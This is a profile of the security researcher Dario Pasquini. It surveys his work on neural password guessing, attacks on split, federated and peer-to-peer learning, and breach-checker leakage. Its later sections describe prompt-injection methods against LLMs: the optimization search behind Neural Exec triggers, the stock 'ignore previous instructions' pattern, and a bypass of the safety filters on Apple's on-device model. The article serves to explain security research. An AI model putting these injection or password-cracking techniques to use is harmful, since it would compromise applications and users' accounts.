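# Dario Pasquini: career and research in machine-learning security

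## Doctoral work in Rome on guessing passwords, 2018 to 2021

Dario Pasquini is a computer security researcher who studies machine learning, usually by attacking it. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Sapienza University of Rome on guessing passwords with neural networks. He then broke several schemes for collaborative learning, in which multiple parties train one model while each keeps its own data. Since 2024 he has worked mostly on software that runs on large language models. He is now Head of AI at the security company Cracken.

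Security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. In his CV, Pasquini says he aims for security without "trust, ideal assumptions, and optimistic threat models", but admits that in practice he spends most of his time breaking things. His home page describes him as a "Semi-honest-model-unbeliever". A semi-honest party follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it sees. In much of his work, Pasquini drops that assumption and studies what fails.

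His later papers use a few more terms. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that is trained on text and produces text in reply to an input. An LLM agent is a program in which an LLM chooses actions, such as running commands, and reads their results. Prompt injection is text that someone plants in an LLM's input to replace or steer its task. It is indirect when it arrives through data the LLM reads, such as a web page.

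### Posts and collaborators

The CV gives the following dates, to which the last line adds his present post:

- 2015 to 2017: master's degree in computer science, Sapienza
- 2018 to 2021: doctorate in computer science, Sapienza
- April 2019 to April 2020: visiting researcher, Stevens Institute of Technology, New Jersey
- May 2020 to September 2021: research fellow, National Research Council (CNR), Italy
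- October 2021 to March 2024: postdoctoral researcher, EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland
- April to October 2024: visiting faculty, George Mason University, Virginia
- From November 2024: principal researcher, RSAC Labs, working from Switzerland
- Since then: Head of AI, Cracken

He has also done contract work on passwords, recovering cryptocurrency passwords for DSEC Labs in December 2023 and working on audits of login systems for the German firm Detack in April 2024.

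Computer security researchers publish their best work at conferences rather than in journals. The most prestigious are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS. Pasquini's CV lists eight papers as "top-tier", all from the first three.

His thesis adviser was Massimo Bernaschi, a specialist in parallel computing. The University of Rome Tor Vergata's page *Massimo Bernaschi* describes him as chief technology officer of CNR's Institute for Applied Computing and an adjunct professor at Sapienza, after ten years at IBM. GARR, the consortium that runs Italy's research network, reports that Nvidia made him a CUDA Fellow for his contributions to programming graphics processors. Pasquini's two publications outside security came from working with Bernaschi in this field. In 2020 they and Pasqua D'Ambra published a method for solving very large systems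 of linear equations on graphics processors.

The longer collaboration is with the cryptographer Giuseppe Ateniese, who co-wrote all of the eight top-tier papers except a 2023 paper on peer-to-peer learning. It began at Stevens, where Ateniese chaired the computer science department and Pasquini spent the second year of his doctorate. Both men later worked at George Mason. George Mason University's *Mason welcomes new Eminent Scholar in Cybersecurity* (2021) announced Ateniese's arrival from Stevens in September 2021, by which time he and Pasquini had finished three password papers together. Ateniese had also taught at Sapienza earlier, which may be how the two came into contact.

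### What was wrong with simulated attackers

A well-run website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. The hash is the output of a one-way function applied to the password and a random token called a salt. In an offline attack, a thief who has copied the table of hashes cannot reverse them but can hash guesses as fast as the hardware allows and look for matches. An online attacker, who has to type guesses into the login page, is soon locked out. How many passwords an offline attacker recovers depends on how slow the hash function is and which strings the attacker tries first. A password model is a method for choosing and ordering those strings. Defenders need good password models as much as thieves do, because a password's strength is usually measured by the number of guesses a competent attacker would need to reach it.

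In the thesis, *Enabling secure passwords via Deep Learning*, Pasquini argued that existing models did not describe competent attackers. They used the same fixed strategy against every target, although people who use the same site tend to share a language, interests and a password policy, and real attackers exploit this as they go. Researchers also relied on probability models that professionals rarely use. Professionals prefer dictionary attacks, which take a list of words and known passwords and vary each entry by rule, and they spend years tuning the lists and rules. Researchers who tried to imitate them mostly used default settings. Both errors make passwords look safer than they are.

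In his thesis, Pasquini also criticized the strength meters that people see when they choose a password. The most accurate meters were black boxes that produced a single number. Others gave advice, but only for cases their designers had coded by hand, such as repeated characters.

Pasquini's doctoral thesis is based on three papers from 2019 and 2020, two about modelling attackers and one about password strength meters. He left out a 2019 workshop paper on forcing generative models to output arbitrary data, an attack on split learning (a form of collaborative learning), and his numerical work.

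### Guessing from a map of passwords

The first paper builds on *PassGAN* (Hitaj, Gasti and colleagues, 2017), which Ateniese co-wrote. *PassGAN* applied a generative adversarial network (GAN) to leaked passwords. A GAN trains two networks against each other. Here, a generator produces strings, and a critic learns to distinguish them from real passwords. The method worked, but it needed up to ten times as many guesses as older tools to match the same number of passwords.

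In *Improving Password Guessing via Representation Learning* (2019, published at IEEE S&P in 2021), Pasquini, Gangwal and colleagues first fixed a flaw in how the GAN was trained. Real passwords reach the critic as exact zeros and ones, which a generator can only approximate, so the critic could easily distinguish real passwords from generated ones. Adding a little random noise to the real passwords removed this clue and allowed 30 times as many training steps. They trained the new GAN on 80% of RockYou, a leak of about 14 million distinct passwords from a gaming company, and held back the rest for testing. After ten billion guesses, it had matched 40.5% of the held-back passwords, compared with 26.0% for PassGAN.

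The more original part of the work concerns how the generator arranges passwords. The generator turns each point in a 128-dimensional latent space into a string. Nobody specifies which point should yield which string, but the mapping is smooth, so neighbouring points yield similar passwords. Points near the one for "jimmy91" yield "jimmy11", "jimmy21" and "mimmy91", while points further away yield less similar strings such as "missy11". An attacker can therefore choose which region of the space to search. To find where a given string belongs, the researchers trained a second network, an encoder, that maps strings to points. In one version, the encoder received passwords with characters missing and a decoder had to restore them, so the pair also learned to place incomplete strings.

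Suppose someone remembers that an old password was "jimmy" plus two more characters. The encoder takes "jimmy\*\*", with blanks for the unknown positions, and returns a point near the middle of the region where such passwords lie. The program draws random points around it from a bell-shaped distribution, the decoder turns each into a string, and the program discards any string that does not fit the pattern. The most frequent results in the paper were "jimmy11", "jimmy13" and "jimmy01". Nine of the top ten ended in two digits, which is what people mostly add to a name, and the tenth was "jimmyes". A model that writes passwords from left to right can also complete "jimmy\*\*", because the known part comes first, but "\*\*\*\*\*91" is much harder because the model would have to explore a vast number of beginnings to find those that lead to the right ending.

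To measure this, the researchers took passwords from the LinkedIn leak, blanked out about half the characters in each, and kept patterns with at least four known and five unknown characters. They grouped the patterns by how many LinkedIn passwords matched them and tested 30 from each group. They compared their method with HashCat, the standard dictionary-attack program; OMEN, which predicts each character from the few before it; PCFG, which learns templates such as "word plus digits"; and FLA, a recurrent neural network from 2016 that was then the most accurate academic model. They also included a combined attacker, counting a password as guessed if any of several tools guessed it. The table gives the average share of matching passwords that each method found.

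| Passwords fitting the pattern | OMEN | HashCat | PCFG | FLA | Combined | Latent space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 43.8% | 55.6% | 75.5% | 79.4% | 86.2% | 81.4% |
| 50 to 150 | 27.4% | 36.6% | 57.9% | 63.7% | 72.1% | 86.1% |
| 10 to 15 | 11.8% | 20.1% | 40.1% | 39.8% | 51.0% | 84.8% |
| 1 to 5 | 5.6% | 9.0% | 15.3% | 15.0% | 22.8% | 77.2% |

The bottom row is striking, but the methods were not tested in the same way. The rivals cannot generate guesses for a specific pattern, so each produced up to ten billion guesses in its ordinary order, and the researchers kept those that fit. The new method made ten million guesses per pattern, all of which fit. The table therefore measures the ability to target a pattern, and is weaker evidence of which model predicts passwords best. Where many passwords fit and targeting matters little, the combined attacker still wins. The bottom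 row is also noisy, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

Pasquini used the same map to build his first dynamic attacker, which changes strategy as it learns about the target. It begins by sampling the whole latent space. Once it has guessed enough passwords correctly, it samples instead from a mixture of small bell curves, one centred on the point of each password guessed so far. This shifts its guesses towards the kinds of password the site's users seem to prefer, without retraining the network.

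This helps more when the target's passwords are unusual. On LinkedIn, an ordinary English-heavy leak, the method guessed up to 10% more passwords than the static version but still fewer than FLA and PCFG. On Youku, a Chinese video site whose users' habits differ from RockYou's, it outperformed all the other tools combined. On Zomato, a food-delivery service where some 40% of the passwords were random six-character tokens, it found up to five times as many as the static version and guessed more than half the set in under a billion attempts. Even on LinkedIn, it picked up site-specific habits that general models miss. It guessed one password containing the site's name after 3.4 billion attempts, while FLA would have needed about 8 quadrillion.

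In Pasquini's view, this meant that a password's strength depends partly on what the site's other users chose. A password that is hard to guess in general can become easy once an attacker has recovered neighbouring passwords.

### Dictionary attacks that adapt

The GAN attack was slow. In a later benchmark it made about 34,000 guesses a second, compared with more than 900,000 for HashCat on the same machine. Speed is one reason professionals stay with dictionary attacks. Pasquini, Cianfriglia and colleagues (2020) therefore applied the dynamic idea to dictionary attacks in *Reducing Bias in Modeling Real-world Password Strength via Deep Learning*, which appeared at USENIX Security in 2021. Its threat model is an offline attacker with a limited number of guesses and, in the experiments, no prior knowledge of the target.

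A dictionary attack applies mangling rules, which are small scripted changes, to each word in a list. One rule turns "letmein" into "Letmein", another into "letmein99", and another into "l3tm3in". HashCat tries every rule on every word, but people add digits to names and repeat short words but not long ones. Most combinations of word and rule therefore produce strings that nobody would pick.

The researchers trained a network to predict which combinations of word and rule are worth trying. To get training data, they simulated an attack on a collection of about 400 million distinct leaked passwords, using LinkedIn passwords as the word list, and recorded which rules produced a match from which words. Over 95% of attempts missed, so they used a training objective that gives less weight to easy cases. The network takes a word and in one pass returns a score between 0 and 1 for every rule in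 the set (the smallest set has 3,120). This score, written π(w, r) for word w and rule r, estimates the chance that applying r to w gives a real password. The attack uses the rule only if π(w, r) > 1 − β, where β is a number the attacker sets. At β = 1 every rule passes, which gives the standard attack. At β = 0.5 only 10 to 15% of the rules passed for a typical word, but the number of matches hardly changed.

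The second change adds each password the attack guesses correctly to the word list, then mangles it in turn. In an attack on phpBB, a software site, the word "steph" led by chance to "phpphp", and from there to a cluster of passwords containing "php". Pasquini and his co-authors suspected that professionals already did this routinely, though they found no published description. A word list of 184,000 phpBB passwords recovered about 15% of a leak from Animoto, a video service, without this feedback and about 80% with it. A list some 200 times as long did about as well without feedback. This was among the most favourable cases, because so short a list leaves the most room for improvement, and the attack also made many more guesses with feedback on. The gain was small on other pairs of list and target.

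The feedback creates extra combinations to guess, but the network prunes them. The combined attack, AdaMs, also raises or lowers the threshold for each rule according to how often that rule has succeeded so far. Across four word lists, three rule sets and four targets, AdaMs beat the standard attack with the same settings and on average needed fewer guesses. It also achieved its purpose of making the choice of word list matter much less, so a researcher with a poor list no longer overestimates password strength.

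The results against other models were closer. When all the models started from RockYou, AdaMs did better than FLA on two of three leaks and tended to beat PCFG on all three. It roughly equalled the earlier GAN attack while producing guesses about 20 times as fast, and it ran only about a quarter slower than plain HashCat. The paper does not compare AdaMs with human experts. In 2015 Blase Ur and colleagues had found that the password-recovery professionals they recruited far outperformed every automatic tool, and that gap motivated the whole project. In place of experts, Pasquini and colleagues split a leak in two and used one half as an ideal word list for guessing the other. Starting from RockYou, AdaMs did about as well as the ideal list on MyHeritage, a genealogy site, but worse on Youku, where too few of the starting words were Chinese.

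### Scoring a password one character at a time

Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi presented the third paper, *Interpretable Probabilistic Password Strength Meters via Deep Learning*, at ESORICS, a European security conference, in 2020. They wanted a meter that would colour each character red or green, so that users could keep most of a password they liked and change only its weak characters.

Models such as FLA already give each character a probability, but they work from left to right, so the first character gets the same score whatever follows it. In "(password)", the opening bracket is a decent choice on its own, but the closing one makes it part of a common pattern. The new meter therefore scores each character given all the others. It blanks out one character, uses a network much like the autoencoder of the first paper to predict what belongs there, and reads off the probability of the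 original character. A high probability means that the rest of the password makes the character easy to guess. Adding the closing bracket to "(password" raised the probability of the opening one about 15-fold.

The meter multiplies the character probabilities together to get an overall score. This product does not always rank passwords in the order of their true probabilities, although the researchers said it does. Imagine a site with only four passwords: "aa" with 40% of users, and "ab", "ba" and "cc" with 20% each. In "cc" each character fully determines the other, so the product is 1. For "aa" it is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, although "aa" is twice as common. The evidence for the overall score is therefore its test results, which are respectable. The researchers trained the meter on RockYou and compared its ranking with the real frequencies of ten million passwords from a collection of about 250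 leaks, using a correlation that gives most weight to errors on weak passwords. FLA scored 0.217, the largest version of the new meter 0.207, and the best of the simpler statistical models 0.193. The smallest version of the meter scored 0.199 and takes up 6.6 megabytes, compared with FLA's 60. A small size matters because the meter should run inside a web page, so that the password never leaves the user's computer.

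In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the meter's advice on single characters. They changed one to three characters in each of the 10,000 most common passwords and attacked the results with HashCat, PCFG and OMEN. The attacks failed to guess 35% of the passwords with two random changes and 76% of those with two changes that followed the meter's advice. Two guided changes also protected more passwords than three random ones.

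Both figures assume an attacker who doesn't know about the meter. If many people took its advice, attackers would learn the typical substitutions, and Pasquini and his co-authors warned that a real version must pick its suggestions at random. They also ran no user study. One automatic three-character change turned "goodgirl" into "u9odgir3", and it is far from clear that anyone would remember the new password or keep it instead of changing it back.

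### Neural guessing since then

Later researchers have mostly swapped in newer kinds of network. PassGPT, which uses the architecture behind LLMs, guessed roughly 20% more unseen passwords than PassGAN, according to *PassGPT+* (2026). That paper also examines whether models pretrained on ordinary text bring useful knowledge to the task, and tries diffusion, a technique better known from image generators. Progress has been uneven. *MoPE* (2025), which uses specialist models for different password structures, still treated the nine-year-old FLA as the state of the art for offline guessing, and beat it by 0.5% to 39% depending on the test. Progress is also hard to measure, partly because research groups have tested on different leaks under different rules, so percentages from separate papers are rarely comparable. *MAYA* (2025) tries to fix this with a common benchmark that runs six generative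 models on eight real leaks.

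## Attacks on collaborative learning and the EPFL years, 2020 to 2024

In late 2020, while still a doctoral student, Pasquini turned to the question of whether several parties can train a neural network together without revealing their data to one another. Hospitals, for example, would get better diagnostic models if they pooled their patients' records, but privacy laws restrict this. Collaborative learning offers a way around this restriction because the parties share only intermediate results of the training.

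The best-known form of collaborative learning is federated learning, which Google has used for the suggestions on its phone keyboard. A central server sends the current model to the users. Each user computes an update, the change that would make the model fit their own data better, and sends it back. The server averages the updates and starts the next round. The update is often a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction to adjust each of the model's parameters.

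Keeping data on users' devices does not by itself keep it private, because every update they send depends on that data. By 2020, researchers could often reconstruct a user's images from an update by searching for images that would have produced the same update, a technique known as gradient inversion. Many protections worked only if the server was semi-honest, meaning that it followed the protocol but might try to learn about users' data from what it received. A well-known company might behave that way, but users cannot check. The server also influences what users compute, and Pasquini's attacks mostly exploit that influence. On his home page, Pasquini writes that in this field he plays "for the good team; the red one", red being the attackers' colour in security exercises.

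### Hijacking split learning

He first attacked split learning, which suits phones, sensors and other weak devices because the server does most of the computing. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) described the attack in *Unleashing the Tiger*, which appeared at CCS in 2021.

In split learning, the clients agree on a neural network and cut it in two. Each client holds its private data and the first few layers, called f. The server holds the remaining layers. To train the network, a client runs a batch of private images through f and sends the output to the server. The server finishes the calculation, measures the error on the agreed task and returns a gradient, which the client uses to adjust f. The client then passes f to the next client, who does the same. The server never receives the images. It does not know the weights or design of f, so it has no obvious way to turn the output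 back into images.

The weakness is that a client cannot tell what the gradient is for. A dishonest server can drop the agreed task and train f to produce output that the server can decode. The server needs a public dataset of the same general kind as the private one, such as other people's faces if the clients hold faces. It uses the public images to train an encoder, which turns an image into a code the same size as the output of f, and a decoder, which turns the code back into the image. If f gave every image the same code as the encoder does, the decoder would work on the clients' images too.

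The server cannot train f towards that goal directly, because it would have to know the private images. It therefore trains a third network, a discriminator, to distinguish the encoder's codes from the output of f, and sends the clients gradients that make f better at fooling the discriminator. This is the principle of the GAN that Pasquini had used on passwords, except that here the clients unwittingly train the generator. When the two sets of codes have become hard to distinguish, the server applies its decoder:

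reconstructed image = decoder(f(private image))

The discriminator compares the two sets of codes only as a whole, so f could in principle make the sets match while giving one person's face the code of another's. The evidence that the attack recovers the right images therefore comes from experiments.

The researchers tested the attack on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, characters from many alphabets and celebrity faces. The reconstructions closely resembled the originals in all four cases. Digits and clothing took about 1,000 rounds of training, the characters 2,000 and the faces 3,000. A dishonest server can keep training going that long because the clients rely on it to tell them when the model is good enough. Giving the clients more layers, which was supposed to make their data safer, slowed the attack but hardly changed the final result.

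In these tests the server's public images came from the same collection as the private ones, which makes the attack easier. The researchers also attacked the celebrity faces using a public set with a much wider range of ages and ethnicities, and the error barely rose. When they removed one digit from the public set, the server could still reconstruct it, though reconstructions of zeros were noticeably worse. In a variant of the attack, the server replaced the decoder with a classifier and inferred the gender of the people in the private photographs with over 90% accuracy.

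An existing defence had the clients train f to make its output less statistically dependent on its input. On the digits, this stopped the attack only when the clients gave that goal so much weight that the network could no longer learn anything useful. Even then, the server could overcome the defence by multiplying its gradients by 25. The attack also looked hard to detect, since clients hold only part of the network and cannot test it on the agreed task.

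The researchers saw no way to prevent the attack without redesigning the protocol. Others have since proposed defenses, and *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025), a paper on attacks on split learning, cites one scheme designed specifically to withstand this attack and others based on encryption. Computing on encrypted data takes a lot of processing, which weakens the main attraction of split learning, its low computing requirements.

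Dishonest clients can also attack split learning. In 2017, Ateniese, Briland Hitaj and Fernando Perez-Cruz showed that one participant in federated learning could generate typical examples of another's data. Advocates of split learning claimed that it prevented this, but Pasquini and colleagues adapted the attack to it and made it work with one dishonest client among ten honest ones.

### Getting around secure aggregation

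At EPFL, Pasquini worked in Carmela Troncoso's Security and Privacy Engineering Laboratory (SPRING). According to his CV, he taught privacy-preserving machine learning in a master's course on privacy-enhancing technologies in 2022/2023, and served on the committees that chose papers for CCS and USENIX Security in 2023. He wrote three papers with Troncoso, the last of which, *Neural Exec*, was about LLMs.

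His first paper from EPFL, written with Ateniese and Danilo Francati of Aarhus University in Denmark, concerned secure aggregation, then one of the most trusted defences against gradient inversion. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the users' updates and nothing else about them. In the version that Keith Bonawitz and colleagues proposed for federated learning in 2017, each pair of users shares a secret random number, which one adds to their update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks like noise, but the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together. With thousands of users, the sum should reveal little about any one of them.

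Bonawitz and colleagues had proved their protocol secure even against a malicious server. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, published at CCS in 2022, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) pointed out that the proof covers only the addition. The server chooses the model that each user trains, so it can influence the numbers that go into the sum, and nothing in the protocol forces it to send everyone the same model.

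The server can send the real model to one target user and a sabotaged one to everyone else. Common neural networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. In the sabotaged model, the server sets the parameters so that a whole layer always outputs zero. Small changes to that layer then make no difference, so its gradient is zero. The other users therefore contribute zeros, and the sum is exactly the target's update. The server can then apply gradient inversion to that update despite secure aggregation. The attack takes a single round and works with any number of users.

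This version is easy to notice because honest training almost never produces an update made up entirely of zeros. The researchers therefore built a subtler one, which only tests whether the target's data include a particular image. It uses the gradient of just two of the network's parameters. The server retrains much of the target's copy so that these two receive a non-zero gradient only if the batch contains the chosen image or a very similar one. In the other copies, it sets both parameters to zero, which keeps their gradient at zero too. Honest updates also contain many zeros, so users can't easily spot the attack.

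The researchers tested the attack on six combinations of three image datasets, using one dataset as the private data and another to train the detector. They tried 50 target images for each combination. The attack was right about 99% of the time with batches of up to 128 images, and over 96% in the worst configuration. It never missed a target that was present, and its false alarms were caused by images that the network represented in a similar way.

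Both attacks need a dishonest server and users who cannot compare the models they receive. To remove the second condition, the paper proposes that each user compute the masks from both the shared secret and the model they received. If two honest users hold different models, their masks no longer cancel and the server gets only noise. This adds no round of messages, but users need a trustworthy way to know one another's cryptographic keys. A survey, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), likewise recommends checking that all users have the same model. Such a check does not stop a server from sending the same malicious model to everyone. It also does not suit asynchronous federated learning, where users legitimately work on different versions.

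### Training without a server

*On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) tested the claim that peer-to-peer learning is more private than federated learning and concluded that it was false. Supporters had generally made the claim without testing it. Peer-to-peer learning removes the server, a potential danger in federated learning. Each user trains their own copy of the model, exchanges it with a few neighbours and replaces it with the average. After many rounds the copies converge. Mathilde Raynal also worked at SPRING, and the paper appeared at IEEE S&P in 2023.

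The problem starts because information travels slowly. In a chain of users who average only with their immediate neighbours, the second user's model makes up half of the first user's new one, while the fifth user's contribution arrives with a weight of 1/54. Until the models converge, each mostly reflects its owner's data and that of the people nearby. Neighbours receive this model directly, whereas users in federated learning see only an average over everybody.

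The researchers measured the effect with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given item was in someone's training data. They trained image classifiers on several networks, including a grid in which everyone has four neighbours and a real social network of 32 people. For each, they averaged 16 runs with a randomly chosen attacker and compared the results with federated training at the same level of overfitting. An attacker who followed the protocol did better in the peer-to-peer system than in federated training, but the difference disappeared once the copies converged.

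An attacker who broke the protocol did even better. In the paper's "echo attack", the attacker sends the victim an estimate of the victim's own contribution, which makes the victim's model overfit to the victim's data. The researchers report a fourfold increase in the generalization error, the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data. In one setup, the victim's error averaged about ten times that of other users.

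Adding more neighbours reduces each person's influence, but it also lets an attacker see more of the system. Someone connected to all of a victim's neighbours can work out what the victim's model was before the latest training step, subtract it and obtain the gradient, just as a federated server would. They can also control the victim's model. Suppose each model is a single number, the victim's is 2 and an honest neighbour's is 4. If the attacker sends 24, the average of the three is 10, and the attacker can produce any other average by sending a different number. Limiting how far one neighbour can move the average weakens such attacks, but it also keeps each model closer to its owner's data, so the model leaks more.

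In theory, secure aggregation among fully connected users would make peer-to-peer learning as secure as federated learning against an attacker who follows the protocol. But every user would then have to communicate as much as a server does, which would remove the advantage of having no server. An attacker with two accounts might also compare two sums that differ only by the victim's update. More efficient protocols may help. *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024), which cites the attack, addresses private aggregation that still works when users drop out.

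The strongest attacks depend on the attacker's freedom to choose neighbours, which most peer-to-peer systems allow. Pasquini and colleagues accept that people who connect only to users they trust can be safe. This may be realistic for a handful of hospitals that know one another, but it is much less so in an open network. A central authority could assign neighbours instead, but users would have to trust it as much as the server it replaced.

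### A password model that configures itself

Pasquini returned to passwords in *Universal Neural-Cracking-Machines* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Troncoso, 2023), which appeared at IEEE S&P in 2024. His doctoral work had shown that a good attacker adapts to the target site, but the adaptation began only once the attacker had guessed some passwords. The new paper presented a way to adapt before the first guess.

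It is written largely for system administrators who want an accurate strength meter. They hold only hashes of their users' passwords, so they cannot train a model on the passwords themselves. They could train one on leaks from similar sites, but these are hard to find and training takes expertise. They do, however, have their users' email addresses. If many addresses end in ".pl", for instance, the passwords probably contain Polish words.

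The researchers trained the system's two networks together. The first reads up to 8,192 of the site's email addresses, each split into name, provider and domain. It condenses them into a single list of 756 numbers using an attention mechanism, in effect a weighted average with learned weights. This list, called the configuration seed, sets the starting state of the second network, FLA, the 2016 password model that Pasquini had compared with his own models in his doctoral work. Computing the seed takes under a second and requires no retraining.

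To learn how addresses relate to passwords, the system needs many separate leaks. The researchers found them in the collection of Cit0day, a service that sold stolen credentials until its collection was stolen in 2020. After cleaning, the collection contained 11,922 leaks with about 120 million accounts. The researchers trained the system on roughly 90% of the leaks and tested it on the rest, removing from the test set anyone who also appeared in the training set.

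On 100 test leaks, the new model guessed on average 3.4 times as many passwords in its first 100 guesses as an ordinary FLA trained on the same data. The advantage shrank with more guesses, so it mostly concerns the weakest passwords, the ones a meter most needs to catch. One user of an Italian medical site had chosen "pippicalzelunghe", the Italian name of Pippi Longstocking. The ordinary model estimated that an attacker would need 2 × 10¹⁸ guesses to find it, which is practically impossible, while the new model estimated 4 × 10⁹, which an offline attacker could easily make.

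The model also did slightly better than versions of FLA trained for each of six language groups. The improvement seems to depend on varied training data, because a version trained only on English leaks had no significant advantage. The method also relies on addresses carrying some information about passwords. Where they did not, it performed about as well as the ordinary model.

A strength meter runs in the visitor's browser, so anyone can download it along with its seed, which might reveal whose addresses went into the seed. The researchers therefore offer a version with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one person can affect the result. For two sets of users that differ by one person, the probability of any given outcome differs by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small probability that the guarantee fails. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The paper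 reports ε below 1, a factor of less than 2.72, with only a limited loss of accuracy.

The guarantee weakens each time an administrator computes a new seed from the same users. It covers only the site's users, not the people in Cit0day whose stolen passwords trained the model. The researchers published the trained model for anyone to use. Attackers can use it as easily as administrators can, because a thief who copies a table of hashes usually gets the email addresses too.

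### Leaks from a breach checker

The other 2024 paper was about services that tell people whether their password has appeared in a breach. Early services looked only for exact matches. Attackers also try small variations, since someone whose password "sunshine1" has leaked may well have changed it to "sunshine2". In *Might I Get Pwned*, Pal, Islam and colleagues (2021) presented MIGP, a protocol they designed to also warn users if a similar password has leaked. It is supposed to hide the user's password from the service and the service's collection of stolen passwords from the user. Pal and colleagues worked with the internet company Cloudflare to deploy it.

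*Breach Extraction Attacks* (2023), by Pasquini, Francati, Ateniese and Evgenios Kornaropoulos of George Mason University, examined whether the collection of stolen credentials stays hidden. The attacker is a semi-honest client, who follows the protocol but tries to extract credentials from the answers. Pasquini usually regards that assumption as too generous to the defender, so an attack that succeeds under it is all the more serious.

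The warning about similar passwords helps honest users, but an attacker can also use it to learn that a guess is close. The researchers formalized what the protocol leaks and measured how much this helps an attacker guess the stored passwords. They also found that Cloudflare's implementation leaked more than the protocol did. They proposed MIGP 2.0, a revised protocol designed to minimize the leakage and block the attacks. Francati presented the work to MongoDB's cryptography research group in September 2024. The paper was a finalist for best cryptographic attack at that year's Pwnie Awards, which hackers and security researchers give for notable work in their field.

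## The turn to large language models and George Mason University, 2024

Pasquini published his first paper on LLMs in March 2024, his last month at EPFL, with Troncoso and Martin Strohmeier of armasuisse, Switzerland's defence procurement office. At George Mason, between April and October, he wrote two more LLM papers with Ateniese and Evgenios Kornaropoulos, who had worked with him on the breach-checker attack. They came out in July and October. On his home page, he lists LLMs and agents first among his interests.

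The papers build on one another. The March paper made prompt injection more effective against a known model. The July paper showed how to find out which model an application uses, and the October paper used prompt injection to defend computers against LLM agents.

### Injections found by search

An LLM receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one continuous text. A program that translates web pages, for instance, puts an instruction to translate before the page's text, and the model has to infer from context which words are instructions. Prompt injection exploits this by placing an attacker's instruction in the material. In *Neural Exec*, Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024) divided an injection into a payload, which is the instruction the attacker wants the model to follow, and an execution trigger, which is the surrounding text that makes the model follow the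 payload instead of treating it as part of the page.

People had so far written triggers by hand, often as some version of an order to ignore all previous instructions. Pasquini and his co-authors had a program search for them instead. Let G(α) be the model's response to a payload α on its own, and let Σ(T(α)) be someone else's prompt Σ with the payload and a trigger T buried in it. The search looks for the trigger that maximizes

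the average of P( G(α) | Σ(T(α)) ) over many prompts Σ and payloads α,

where P is the probability that the model gives that response. In other words, the model should behave as if the payload were its only input. Because the search averages over many tasks and payloads, the attacker can reuse the trigger with a new payload without searching again. The program starts from random text and keeps swapping in small pieces that raise the probability. It adapts a method that Andy Zou and colleagues had published in 2023 for getting models to ignore their safety training. To choose promising swaps it needs the model's parameters, so it works directly only on models that anyone can download.

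The search can also pursue other goals. Many applications split long documents into chunks and give the model only those most relevant to the user's question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This often splits hand-written injections or leaves them out. The researchers therefore looked for compact triggers that hardly changed the apparent subject of the surrounding text. With chunks of 500 characters, a common default, about 80% of their injections reached the model whole.

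They tested the method on four open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and OpenChat 3.5, using 100 combinations of prompt and payload not used in the search. The learned triggers worked 91% of the time on average, at least twice as often as the best of 12 hand-written ones. The gap was widest on OpenChat 3.5, which had resisted the hand-written triggers unusually well.

The 91% applies only once the injection has reached the model, so the overall success rate would be lower in an application that retrieves chunks. It also includes cases where the model carried out both the attacker's task and the original one. The comparison favours the learned triggers too, because the researchers tuned each one to the model under test, while the hand-written ones were general-purpose. But a real attacker who knows the model can also tune a trigger to it.

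The learned triggers are hard to catch with filters that look for known phrases. They are a jumble of words, punctuation and bits of code, with little resemblance to any hand-written attack. Adding them to a blocklist would not help much, because the search can always produce more. Two searches on Mistral-7B that differed only in their random starting point produced equally effective triggers that shared just 5% of their tokens (the small units of text that a model reads).

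Many of the triggers contained stray programming symbols or imitations of the tags that mark where an instruction begins. Pasquini and his co-authors advised developers to remove such tags, and anything similar, from untrusted text and to treat misplaced code as a warning sign. They acknowledged that an attacker could get around the second check with well-formed code. Attackers can also use these patterns to design triggers. The researchers did so by hand, and their new trigger worked about five times as often on ChatGPT-4 as the earlier hand-written ones, although they had no access to that model's parameters.

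### Prompt injection since Neural Exec

*Neural Exec* appeared at AISec, a workshop at CCS 2024, and has since become a standard test for detectors. *DataSentinel* (2025) presents a trained detector that missed almost no Neural Exec attacks when the injected task was, for example, hate speech detection. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) also used Neural Exec to test a new detector. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for long documents, did not include it but did include a closely related attack that uses a similar search to produce a reusable trigger. Trained detectors can evidently catch triggers that a list of phrases would miss. However, an attacker with a copy of the detector could search for triggers that also evade it.

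Other researchers have extended the idea to closed models, which Pasquini and his co-authors had left for future work. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), a program improves its injections by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and its training targets included OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. The goal is also harder than in 2024, because the injection has to make an agent call a tool correctly, for example in a banking task, and not just produce some text. The paper also tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist injections, and found that attacks built from fixed templates almost never worked on it.

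After Pasquini moved to RSAC Labs, he and Petros Efstathopoulos combined a Neural Exec trigger with a way around the safety filters on the small LLM that Apple builds into its operating systems. According to RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, the attack succeeded on 76% of 100 random prompts. They reported it to Apple in October 2025, and Apple hardened its systems in updates released in March 2026. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* gave a rough estimate, extrapolated from the number of App Store reviews, that 100,000 to 1 million people were already using vulnerable apps. RSAC saw no sign that anyone had used the attack in practice.

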